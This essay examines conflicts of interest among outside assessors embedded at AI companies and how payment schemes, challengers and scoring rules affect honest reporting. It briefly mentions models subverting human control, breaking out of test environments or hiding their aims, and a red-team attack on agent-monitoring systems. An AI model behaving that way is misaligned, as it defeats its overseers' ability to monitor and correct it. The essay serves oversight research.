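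An assessor may also hope to work for the company later. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated gave it inflated ratings before they left. The table of contents of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for outside assessors. A waiting period before an assessor may join the company reduces the incentive to write a favorable report in the hope of being hired.

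### Assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work on their premises in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the principle that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| Assessor | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | What the company can keep out of the report |
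|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic provides free use of its models | Anthropic | Any information that isn't already public |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

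Accenture, a consulting firm, is in the position closest to a rating agency's. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could disrupt its own business. Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet.

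METR avoids this problem by refusing payment. It still depends on the companies for access, because it can't assess a secret model without their permission. METR says on its website that it has received access and free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An assessor may soften a report for fear of losing access, just as it might for fear of losing a fee.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR refuses payment, but that doesn't remove these social ties. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant normally can't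 audit people they have lived with or dated.

METR's first big assessment gives some evidence of how independent it is in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

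Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned that Anthropic was less sure in private only because an outsider could read both versions.

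METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but added that the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. An assessor that only wanted to please the company could have left out the point about the threshold.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That reason may well be sincere, and keeping dangerous methods from careless rivals may be good for everyone, but withholding the information also protects Anthropic's business. Because the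 public has to rely on METR's testimony, METR's own conflicts of interest matter more than they would if it had published everything. METR had the right to say how far its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice but notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access don't amount to employee-like access.

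Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the findings but could also block a true report from a frightened engineer, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

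Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. A start-up that might sell itself to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though refusing $5 billion is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

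Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on evidence the public never sees. But the foundation's money for charity depends on OpenAI's value, so even the committee has a stake in the outcome.

A field experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays assessors can make their reports much more accurate. Factories in Gujarat used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 of these factories for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less in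 response.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much difference the central fund made by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developers. Still, AI companies could copy most of the design by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the assessors.

### Rewarding people who find faults

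Some assessors could have the job of looking for flaws in a company's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend using such challengers, including some from outside the company, and expect them to counter the biases and blind spots of the people who built the model.

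A challenger can attack a safety case at many points because the whole argument can fail if one part does. Barrett and colleagues examined a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). If a challenger then showed that one component deserved only 90% confidence, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 86%.

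Companies could go further and pay challengers for each serious flaw they find, as many software companies already do for security bugs. These challengers would also be paid by the outcome, and would probably exaggerate how much each flaw mattered. But others can check a flaw once a challenger points it out, so a challenger's bias does less harm than that of someone who merely says a model is safe. The company shouldn't decide which flaws earn the reward, because rejecting them would save it money and embarrassment.

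An unclaimed reward is reassuring only if the challengers had a fair chance of winning it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safety case has a serious flaw, and that challengers would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 29%. If they have so little access that they would find a flaw only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 47%. Access has already proved useful at Anthropic. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

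Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a less hostile version, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that training didn't encourage models to subvert human control. A specific claim gives a challenger something to disprove, unlike a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

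### Paying for accuracy

Companies could also pay assessors for the accuracy of their forecasts. The payment has to follow a proper scoring rule, under which assessors expect to earn the most by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier score, which penalizes the squared error, is one such rule. A penalty equal to the error itself isn't proper, though it sounds just as fair.

Suppose an evaluator believes a model has a 20% chance of helping with a serious cyberattack this year. The company pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the penalty. The table shows the evaluator's average pay under each rule.

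| Reported chance | Average pay with squared error | Average pay with plain error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $800 | $800 |
| 5% | $817.50 | $770 |
| 20% | $840 | $680 |
| 40% | $800 | $560 |

If evaluators' pay falls with the squared error of their forecasts, they can expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they believe. If it falls with the absolute error instead, they can expect to earn the most by reporting zero for any danger they think is less likely than not, so the company would be paying its staff to ignore those dangers.

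A proper rule works only if the forecaster has no other reason to prefer one answer. Suppose the same evaluator owns $10 million in shares, and each percentage point off their published estimate is worth $3,000 to them because it makes a costly pause slightly less likely. If the maximum payment for accuracy were $2 million, reporting 5% instead of their honest 20% would gain them $45,000 through their shares and lose them $45,000 in expected accuracy pay. Reporting 12.5% would leave them $11,250 better off, because a squared penalty takes little away for small errors. The maximum payment would have to be $15 million to keep their most profitable report within one percentage point of their honest estimate. Replacing the evaluator's shares with cash would be much cheaper.

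This calculation concerns deliberate shading. Rewards for accuracy did little about sincere bias in the earlier experiments, unless people could gather better evidence.

### Why bets on extinction fail

A reader of Scholl's post suggested paying risk evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then giving them an enormous prize. Someone else objected that only people with other income could take the job. The scheme has a more basic problem when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be alive to award the prize or collect it. An ordinary bet on extinction fails for the same reason. A pessimist could lose money but never enjoy winning, so even someone who puts the risk at 90% should refuse.

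Paying the pessimist in advance partly solves this, because the pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Such a bet is also a loan, which makes it a poor measure of anyone's beliefs. Doubling $100 over 13 years equals interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 3% above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030, so the bet made financial sense for him only if he put the chance of disaster above about 27%. At a borrowing rate of 6%, it would have made sense even if he thought there was no risk. For a risk of 1%, a fair repayment on $100 would be about $101 before interest, and a tiny disagreement about interest rates would matter more than the risk. The optimist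 must also trust the pessimist to have money left in 2030, though someone who expected the world to end may have spent it all.

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), pays forecasters for predicting the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as the other group has answered, without waiting for the outcome, even if the question is about extinction. The weakness is that a forecaster who knows that both groups are too optimistic earns more by matching their optimism than by giving a more accurate forecast.

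Evaluators' pay can still depend on real events if they forecast earlier warning signs. An evaluator could forecast whether a model will break out of a test environment within a year, or whether an outside assessor will catch a model hiding its aims, and be paid according to their Brier score when the year ends. The answers would also be useful to regulators long before any catastrophe. But the 2022 tournament suggested that accuracy on such questions may not carry over to forecasts of extinction.

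Even short-term questions need someone to decide the answer. Anthropic and METR looked at the same July models and disagreed about whether the models might have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic itself had written. A forecaster whose pay depended on the answer would need to know in advance which of the two would decide it, and a company that decided alone could choose who got paid.
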